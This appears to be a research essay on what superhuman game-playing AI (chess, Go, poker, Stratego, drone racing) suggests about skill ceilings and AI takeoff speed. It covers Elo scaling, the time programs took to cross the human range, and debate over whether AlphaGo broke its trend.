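# What superhuman game-playing AI shows about skill ceilings and takeoff speed

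## The question and the terms it needs

Programmers have written chess programs since the 1950s, and the early ones played at about the level of a human beginner. Game-playing programs, called engines, are now superhuman at chess and at Go, the East Asian game in which two players surround territory with stones. Superhuman here means stronger than the best human under normal match conditions. Games end in a win, a loss or a draw, and chess organisations have rated their players for decades, so the history of engines is the longest measured record of machines passing human ability.

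Forecasters use this record to think about how quickly AI systems will surpass people once they match them at most kinds of work, a situation with no record of its own. Games have supplied evidence for opposite answers. When DeepMind (2017), Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, it credited the program with accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this speed as evidence that AI could race past human ability, an event nicknamed "foom". By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the climb from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in a January 2018 series of posts for CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, argued that three decades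 of steady chess ratings cast doubt on any "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later disagreed along the same lines, in a debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, as a sudden leap over earlier Go programs. Christiano pointed to chess engines, which improved smoothly. The essay calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which the two sides can go on answering each other's analogies with new ones indefinitely.

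### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it across most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers measure it in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be a large acceleration. The two measures can also give different results, because a laboratory could make large gains in ability before it sells anything. Game records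 show ability but not economic output, so they provide evidence about takeoff speed on Bostrom's measure but almost none on Christiano's.

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability speed up the work that produces its next gains. Some writers use the term only when no humans are involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), for example, applies it to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and reports that the company has not reached that point. By the broader definition, the process has already started. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the research directions.

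Forecasters hold roughly three positions on how quickly AI will go from human-level to far superhuman ability. The gradual view is that AI will speed up AI research a little before it speeds it up a lot, so the transition will take years and outsiders will see it happening. The rapid view is that AI that does most of the research will create a feedback loop and compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside one laboratory. The bottleneck view is that scarce hardware or data, or increasingly hard problems, will limit the pace even after AI has automated the research, and a decade or more could pass before superintelligence.

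Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also cites, illustrates the worry about bottlenecks. If AI cut the time for four-fifths of a research project to zero, the remaining fifth would take as long as before, so the whole project would go only five times faster. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a similar view. It accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

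The best evidence on these positions would be direct measurement of how much AI research AI systems now do, and how much faster the research goes as a result. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories hold the most informative data of this sort and do not publish them. Game records are appealing, despite their defects, because they are public and, in chess, cover the whole range from beginner to far beyond the human champion.

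### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. Search works through the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. Evaluation gives a number to the position at the end of each sequence of moves, usually an estimate of how likely the engine is to win from there. The engine then works back from these positions to the current one, keeping the highest number where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is, because the opponent is expected to find the best reply. It plays the move with the highest number.

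If a computer could follow every line to the end of the game, it would not need to evaluate unfinished positions, because the rules settle who has won a finished game. In most games of interest, the number of lines grows too fast for that. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs on two small games in which it grows at very different rates. A player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering up to 2,401 sequences in Connect Four and nearly 6.9 billion in Pentago.

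Engines limit their search by stopping early and evaluating the positions they reach, and by leaving most lines unexplored. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips lines that cannot change the final choice. As Yudkowsky describes, AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves for the search to concentrate on and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and trained it on games it played against itself.

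An engine can therefore become stronger in several ways. A faster computer examines more positions, a better search wastes fewer of them, and a better evaluation makes each one more informative. Engines also differ in when they use computation. Training compute is the computation a program uses to learn, and playing compute is what it uses to choose moves during a game. An engine with a handwritten evaluation needs little or no training compute, because human programmers have supplied the judgement. AlphaGo Zero had to learn its judgement, which took a great deal of training compute. A chart of engine strength over the years combines the effects of all these factors.

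### The Elo scale

Most of the evidence about engines comes as Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *d* is zero and each player expects half the points. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent.

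| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.566 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 120 | 0.666 | 2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 |

Because a draw is worth half a point, the expected score is a share of the points, not a probability of winning. An engine with a 46-point rating lead, for example, is expected to score about 57 points in 100 games. It could do that by winning 13 and drawing 87, or by winning 57 and losing 43.

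The table's last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older description of the same thing. It gives each player a positive number called strength, and a player of strength *a* facing one of strength *b* expects a share a/(a+b) of the points. A player with twice the opponent's strength therefore expects two points for every one the opponent takes. Elo is this model on a logarithmic scale, as Neumann and Gros set out. Dividing the top and bottom of a/(a+b) by *a* gives 1/(1 + b/a). If a player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, a rating lead of *d* means that b/a equals 10^(−d/400), and substituting this into the fraction gives the Elo formula.

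A given gain in Elo multiplies a player's strength by the same factor, whether the player starts as a beginner or a world champion. Every 120 points doubles strength, and every 400 points multiplies it by ten.

Takeoff speed is therefore hard to read off a graph, because the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten puts the historical growth of chess engines at about 50 Elo points a year. That growth is a straight line when plotted as Elo and an exponential curve, doubling about every 2.4 years, when plotted as strength. Both graphs predict the same game results. Felten prefers Elo as the natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation divides its players into classes 200 points wide, which suggests that chess players think of skill in equal Elo steps. A forum post on AI measurement, *General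 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a case for strength, which has a true zero (a player who always loses) and can be meaningfully doubled. Elo has neither property, so a rating of 2,800 is not "twice as good" as 1,400.

Felten also concedes that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, or the reverse. Chess players' custom is a weak reason to choose one scale over another when the subject is AI. The shape of a rating curve therefore cannot settle whether progress was explosive. For self-improvement, it is more useful to know how much one gain in ability speeds up the next, which neither scale measures.

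### What a rating leaves out

A rating places a player relative to a particular pool of opponents. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would not change any predicted result. DeepMind's chart puts AlphaGo Zero above 5,000, and AI Impacts gives 3,558 for the best chess engine in July 2020, but no chain of games connects these ratings, so they do not mean that AlphaGo Zero was better at Go than the engine was at chess. Even within chess, a comparison between two rating lists is only as good as the match between the lists. AI Impacts, for example, dates superhuman play to 2006 because the engine Rybka was then rated 2,902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, compared with Garry Kasparov's 2,851 among humans.

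Elo also requires strength to fit on a single scale. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and the formula fixes by how much. If A takes two points for each of B's, and B takes two for each of C's, then A should take four for each of C's, or 80 percent of the points. Real players can break this rule. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. With equal numbers of games, all three end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing even though each result is certain. A high rating can therefore hide a weakness that one particular opponent knows how to exploit.

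Ratings work well in games because being good at a game is close to being likely to win it. The two are not quite identical, though. The best chess engines never lose to a human, so their strength relative to any human, measured by the odds of winning, has no upper limit, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding moves that no human would find, and to a large extent by never making a clear mistake. Outside games, skill and the odds of winning are less closely linked. A program that outscores a rival on a programming test 999 times in 1,000 has winning odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it may be only slightly better at programming.

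### From games to AI research

Any inference from games to takeoff needs a correct account of what happened in games, a correct explanation of why it happened, and a reason to think the same causes operate in AI research. Yudkowsky's and Felten's arguments both have this form, and each can go wrong at any of these three steps.

The two sides disagree less about the historical record than it appears, because one cites training time and the other research time. AlphaGo Zero's few days are the time it took to train one finished design, after people had done the research behind it. The 49 years in chess are the time people took to invent, build and improve a long series of engines, on computers that were themselves getting faster. Yudkowsky's better comparison is the two years or so in which Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far superhuman. Those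 two years are also research time, and progress was still much faster than in chess.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about why it ran faster. Yudkowsky credits architecture, arguing that DeepMind found a simpler and better design and that centuries of human Go knowledge turned out to be dispensable. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten recounts, Christiano replies that too few people had cared about computer Go to fill in the intermediate steps, and that leaps like AlphaGo will become rarer once investors put trillions of dollars into AI. Both explanations fit the same ratings, but they lead to different forecasts. Chess ratings are also ambiguous. Felten observes that computing power and algorithms improved exponentially while Elo rose in a straight line. He infers diminishing returns, but a logarithmic scale would turn many kinds of exponential progress into a straight line.

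The step from games to research is the hardest to defend. Writing for Princeton CITP, Felten asks what would follow if designing machines were like chess. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, it would grow roughly like T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential. Felten finds diminishing returns in machine design "very plausible" but admits that nobody can know for sure. Chess ratings cannot settle the question, because an engine that gains 400 points is no better at writing chess engines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

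Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing against itself. But he points out that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argues that anyone who expects slower progress elsewhere should be willing to name the obstacle. He takes that obstacle to be some body of facts about the world that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. Go has no such body of facts, since its rules fit on a page and a program can generate as many games as its computing time allows.

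## How long programs took to go from beginner to champion

The human range is the span of skill from a human beginner to the best human player. AI that matches ordinary people would already be valuable enough to sell, and AI far beyond the best of them could be dangerous. The forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of the human range determines how much time would pass between these two points in a takeoff. If the range is narrow, developers would have little chance to try out safety methods on weaker systems first.

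Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so he thought their brain designs differed far less than the village idiot's and a chimpanzee's. Bostrom later adopted the comparison. The essay is mainly about how much room lies above Einstein, but people often infer from it that even if AI needs decades to reach the village idiot, it should cover the short distance from there to Einstein very quickly.

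AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes that conclusion, partly by arguing that people with nearly identical brains could still differ greatly in ability. Harmful mutations break pieces of people in every generation, and breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse. This does not mean that the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would improve it. Similarly, the worst runners are far slower than the best, although their bodies share a design. AI Impacts concludes that similar brains are weak evidence about how much work AI would need to cross the human range.

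The rest of the reply uses historical records, many collected by AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace. In the games AI Impacts examined, machines appear to have taken decades to get from low-level to top-level human play.

### Crossing times in chess, draughts and StarCraft

The dates when programs beat champions are fairly reliable, but the dates when they reached beginner level are less so, which makes every estimate of the time between the two uncertain.

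In chess, the 49 years run from 1957 to 2006. They start with the Bernstein program, probably the first complete chess program. A chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957, a beginner's rating, but AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got the number. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the end date because that was when Rybka's rating passed the human record. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

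These doubts do not change the overall conclusion. Even if programs reached beginner level ten years later than Moravec's chart suggests, they still took 30 years to get from there to Deep Blue's victory.

The evidence for English draughts (American checkers) is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the time at about 38 years, and at least 33. The estimate starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. Nobody recorded how well the program played at the demonstration, but according to a later history it easily beat novices. The estimate ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title because Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook was close to the best human, but the match did not show that it was better. Most of the data come from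 Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found several discrepancies. AI Impacts is also inconsistent about the early programs, since its general article credits a 1952 program with challenging a respectable amateur.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, although its start and end dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. The start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought that a program without access to hidden information could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win shows a high professional level, not superhuman play. The two dates are also for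 different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

Programs went from beginner to champion faster in other contests. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* looked at limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts 18 years from Loki, a better-than-average program of 1997, to Cepheus, which played an essentially unbeatable strategy in 2015. But an unbeatable strategy is a much higher standard than beating the best human. Polaris, which the project dates to 2007, had already beaten a team of professionals, so the progress from beginner to champion may have taken little more than a decade.

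On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that it would have taken at least ten years starting from beginner level. The fastest case in the poker project's data comes from outside games, in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their error rate fell from about twice the human rate in 2013 to about half of it in 2017.

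### Four ways to time Go

It is unclear when Go programs passed beginner level, because early programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. They could have reached that level at any time after 1968, when the first Go program appeared. Going from beginner to champion therefore took between 30 and 49 years.

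For the end date, Grace uses May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to establish a rating, so Grace also infers strength from a later result. By October, a new version was winning 89 games in 100 against the May version, a strength ratio of 89 to 11 on the Bradley–Terry scale. So even if the May version could win only 11 games in 100 against Ke Jie, whom it had just beaten, the new version would be his equal.

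Thirty to 49 years is the right answer to only one question. Other starting points give much shorter times.

| What the clock measures | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program to champion | First Go program, 1968 | Ke Jie match, 2017 | 49 years |
| Strong amateur to champion | Zen beats a professional with a four-stone handicap, 2012 | Ke Jie match, 2017 | About 5 years |
| One project, from its start to champion | DeepMind begins AlphaGo, about 2014 | Ke Jie match, 2017 | About 3 years |
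| One training run | AlphaGo Zero plays at random, 2017 | It passes the AlphaGo of 2016 | 3 days |

The times are even shorter if they end at an earlier win. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) counts only six months between that match and the time when no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. But those six months start when programs were about to leave the strong amateur level, where they had been for several years.

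Measuring from the first program is most relevant to how much warning the world had. That period includes long stretches when few people worked on Go and computers were slow. Measuring from strong-amateur level leaves out most of the improvement, but it compares programs only with people who have studied the game seriously.

Timing a single project shows how quickly a well-funded team can progress using existing methods. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), notes that researchers had long used self-play in various forms. AlphaGo succeeded many years after TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. DeepMind did not have to invent self-play, so counting only the project's three years understates the research behind AlphaGo.

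AlphaGo Zero went through the whole human range of skill at Go in a single three-day training run, with no new ideas added during the run. Three days would be the right figure for takeoff only if a single run could also take a general AI system through the whole human range without new ideas.

### Later games and races

Since 2017, programs have beaten top players in many more games, including games with hidden information and real-world races. The conditions of these contests vary so much that "beat a champion" can mean different things.

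| Game | System and date | Human level reached | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Libratus, 2017; Pluribus, 2019 | Beat top professionals | No-limit Texas hold 'em, with two players and then six |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, December 2018 | Beat a strong professional 5–0 | Professional match conditions, but disputed limits on how fast it could give commands |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Beat the reigning world champions 2–0 | Both teams chose from 17 characters, out of more than 100 |
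| Diplomacy | Meta's Cicero, 2022 | Top tenth of regular players | 40 games in an anonymous online league |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | Beat the most decorated player 15–1, with 4 draws | 20 games over three weeks; only the human could adapt |
| Drone racing | MonoRace, April 2025 | Beat three world champions | Indoor knockout; one onboard camera |
| Drone racing | TII Racing, January 2026 | Lost 4–5 to a world champion | Indoor best-of-nine final |
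| Generals.io | Unnamed agent, 2026 | Beat the two strongest humans | Over 300 games against them, plus two months on a public ladder |
| Car racing | A2RL cars, September 2026 | Within 0.85 seconds of a professional's lap | Comparison of lap times in testing |

The poker programs did more than copy expert play. Libratus often made "overbets", which are bets much larger than the pot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that overbets were not then part of top-level poker.

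Top human players stayed ahead of programs for much longer in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible configurations, while a Texas hold 'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer took only 3 points out of 20, even though he was paid extra for every win and draw and had been told that the program would not adjust to his play, which left him free to look for weaknesses.

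That score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, which probably represents a larger gap in skill than it would in chess. Good Stratego play involves bluffing and random choices, so competent players beat the very best more often than in chess. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Generals.io, an online war game in which most of the map is hidden, has only several thousand active players, so its best human player has probably faced less competition than a chess or Go champion. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random play in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial.

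In drone racing, the top of the human range can be unsettled. The autonomous drone Swift first beat champion-level pilots in 2022. In April 2025, at a competition in Abu Dhabi, a drone from a Delft University of Technology team beat three human world champions in successive rounds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the organisers' results, which list no finishing time for the three humans in those heats, or for the drone in the final. The drone therefore won partly because its opponents did not finish. It was also faster, with a time of 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the best human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds.

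Other drones have done worse. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a race run by researchers at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), in which the human's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60. In January 2026, TII's racing team lost a final to the world champion Minchan Kim, a result that *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes as a surprise. According to DroneDJ, they had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the last one. The fastest drones can now beat the best pilots, but not yet reliably.

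Autonomous race cars are slightly behind professional drivers. The gap was about 10 seconds a lap in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025, according to Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) figures reported by NTU (2026). RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025) reports that AI cars occasionally beat human benchmark times in the 2025 qualifying runs. In a direct race, however, the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat lapped in 57.57 seconds and the AI car in 59.1, according to *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* by TUM, the Munich university that built the car. The gap was 0.85 seconds in 2026, but that was on a different circuit with a different driver, so it does not prove that the cars improved by the same amount.

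### Slow hardware, low investment or a wide range?

The number of years a program took to go from beginner to champion measures the width of the range of human skill only if hardware and effort stay constant, and in these games neither did. Suppose a program needs a million times more computation to make that climb. If computers double in speed every 18 months and nothing else changes, it takes about 30 years. A company that increases its computation tenfold every year would cover the same range in six years.

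One alternative is to measure the range in computation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better software) moves an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. By that guess, moving from average to three standard deviations above, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, would take roughly 300 times more effective compute. A laboratory could achieve that increase within a few years, or much sooner if it already had the hardware. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and it concerns research professions, not games.

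Christiano explains the delay in Go by low investment, and this probably accounts for part of it. The explanation fits the decades of slow progress before DeepMind started working on the game. Drone racing also improved quickly once competitions with large prizes began. Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed at an annual academic contest was 0.6 metres per second in 2016, slower than walking pace. By 2022, drones were beating champion-level pilots at about 22 metres per second.

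Stratego is a problem for this explanation. Sokota and colleagues describe an earlier industrial effort that involved dozens of researchers, lasted several years and used millions of dollars' worth of computation, but fell short of the best humans. Training their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars. Its main innovation was to keep self-play stable by making large changes to the program's strategy early in training and smaller ones later. The earlier effort had money and fast hardware but lacked the right method, so the time from beginner to champion also depends on how long people take to find a method that works.

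Programs for newer games inherit methods from earlier ones, so their results are not independent tests. The Generals.io program trained for seven days, but that training built on decades of work on self-play. Quick progress from beginner to champion in recent games therefore does not show that the range of human skill in those games is narrower than in chess.

Comparing the time programs took to reach beginner level with the time they then took to reach champion level in the same game avoids some of these problems. Slow hardware and low investment should delay both stages, so the ratio between them is more informative than either time alone. In chess and StarCraft, the first programs were already at about beginner level, and reaching champion level took another 49 and 20 years respectively. Draughts programs took about 5 years to reach beginner level and 38 more to reach champion level. In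 Go, the first stage took at most 19 years and the second at least 30. The second stage was longer in all four games, contrary to what Yudkowsky's line would suggest if it applied to them. AI Impacts argues that such comparisons should remain informative even if recursive self-improvement makes future progress through the human range much faster.

The comparison's weakness is that people also start near the bottom in games. A human beginner can already see, talk and plan, which is most of what separates people from mice, but a chess program needs almost none of this. Much of the difference between a beginner rated 800 and a world champion comes from study, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from board games, for example because training makes less difference to it.

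The game records are therefore good evidence against expecting AI to go quickly from beginner to champion in any particular skill. They are much weaker evidence about the distance between an ordinary mind and Einstein's. Language models provide a closer test of that distance because they work across many subjects. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that the delay was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

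## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in Go

Go programs took at least 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but the last part of that progress seemed to come in one leap. Yudkowsky treats that leap as a warning about AI in general. His argument depends on how big the leap was and what caused it. If it came from sudden investment in a neglected game, it is weak evidence about a field that is already well funded.

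### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump ahead of the earlier trend a discontinuity, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports any discontinuity of at least ten years, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

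AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 technological trends, 20 of which contain at least one jump of ten years or more. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. One jump came from nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

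Chess had no comparable jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish list of chess computers and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. It does find a four-year jump in 2008, when the Swedish testers introduced faster computers and the new engine Rybka 3 at about the same time. Rybka 3 also produced a large jump on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so the faster computers explain only part of the Swedish jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at slightly over five years, so even in chess such estimates can be wrong by a year or more.

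### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

Progress in computer Go had already sped up once before AlphaGo. According to Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, progress was very slow until 2006, and the best programs were about as strong as an average amateur. Programmers then discovered Monte Carlo tree search, which in its early form judged a move by playing many random games from the resulting position. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that the program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on an online Go server. Amateur dan ranks start at 1 for a strong club player and go up to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale.

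AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in October 2015. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind announced the result three months later. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described a win over a professional as something previously thought "at least a decade away". The later matches were against stronger players, and DeepMind published a chart of how much each version had improved.

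| Program | Date | Result | Approximate Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, an earlier program | Before AlphaGo | | 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Beat Ke Jie 3–0 | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Beat Master in 89 of 100 games | Over 5,000 |

Expert surprise is a poor measure of the size of AlphaGo's jump. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, writes that AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before many experts thought possible. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. Christiano complains that DeepMind's marketers could always find an expert who had made a bad forecast.

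### Christiano's estimate

Christiano tried to measure the jump in September 2021, in an online discussion he later published with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano first counted in "stones", a unit of handicap in Go that he used to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points. He thought programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. DeepMind's best program then added about eight more stones. After allowing for extra computing power, Christiano granted a lead of about five years.

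Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He argued that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody could have searched the past for a different one that made the curve look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to the top professional rank in four years was a huge leap, whatever the stones showed, and he doubted that the earlier programs had deserved 5 dan. The encyclopaedia article *Computer Go* gives this doubt some support, because Zen reached that rank in games with only 15 seconds per move. Fast games tend to favour computers, so Zen was probably weaker under normal conditions, which would make the later climb steeper than its rank suggests.

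Christiano replied that his stones were only Elo under another name, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from before AlphaGo. He then repeated the calculation in Elo and got a larger jump. He put the old rate of progress at about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

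The five years run from 2012 to 2017. Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

Christiano made two corrections that reduced the 11-year lead to between seven and nine years. First, at least two of the 11 years came from using more hardware during games, which is not progress in Go programming. Second, ratings from self-play exaggerate the differences between the strongest programs, because a new version may learn to beat its predecessors without improving as much against other opponents. Christiano later added that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, which he called "a lot bigger than 5". He did not explain how he got from the corrected range to ten.

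The change of unit does not explain why Christiano's estimate doubled. At 230 Elo per stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones, or 14 years of progress at the old rate, which gives a lead of nine years before corrections. He got 11 years because he rounded the old rate down to 200 points a year. He also subtracted about three stones for computing power in his first estimate but only two years in his second. Yudkowsky's suspicion about stones was therefore mostly mistaken, but the estimate is sensitive to small choices like these.

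The estimate of how early AlphaGo Zero was is even more sensitive to the choice of trend. Zen gained four ranks in three years, or roughly 300 Elo a year. At that rate, gaining 3,200 points would take between ten and eleven years, and AlphaGo Zero would have been only five or six years early. Three years of ranks from a single program are weak evidence for a trend, but Pascutto's account also suggests that progress sped up after 2006, which a single average for 1980 to 2015 hides.

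### One jump or several

AI Impacts' threshold applies to progress made on one occasion, and DeepMind's progress came in several steps. A rough calculation from DeepMind's chart, using the old rate of 200 points a year and treating Crazy Stone's rating as typical of 2012, gives these leads:

| Step | Elo gained | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,200 | 6 | About 3 | About 3 |
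| Fan to Lee | 600 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Lee to Master | 1,100 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero | About 360 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The last gain comes from the 89 wins in 100 games. The four leads add up to about 11 years, in line with Christiano's uncorrected figure, but no single lead is close to ten years. AI Impacts would probably count even fewer years, because it usually adopts a faster trend after two jumps in a row.

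This result depends on when DeepMind chose to publish. If it had kept AlphaGo secret until October 2017 and then released AlphaGo Zero, the same research would have appeared as a single jump of about 11 years. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the related question of whether ability at Go also jumped inside DeepMind, where the team could see its failed attempts and intermediate versions. Both views matter for takeoff, because rivals and governments would see only the releases, while the laboratory might have more warning.

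AI Impacts does not appear to have published a discontinuity study of Go, which could have settled some of this. Grace's 2020 article for AI Impacts estimates how long programs took to go from beginner to champion, not how far they jumped ahead of their trend. In an earlier list of research projects, quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. A later version of the list, *Promising research projects* (2018, last updated in 2021), omits the project. The completed case studies include chess but not Go. AI Impacts says it has not investigated the related claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. It adds that it would expect more jumps around the arrival of human-level AI if a jump of at least ten years were confirmed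 in recent AI, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

Go programs therefore appear to have ended up roughly five to ten years ahead of their earlier trend, after about two years of unusually fast progress. This is a clear break compared with chess, but small compared with the jumps of a century or more in AI Impacts' collection.

### Neglect or a better idea

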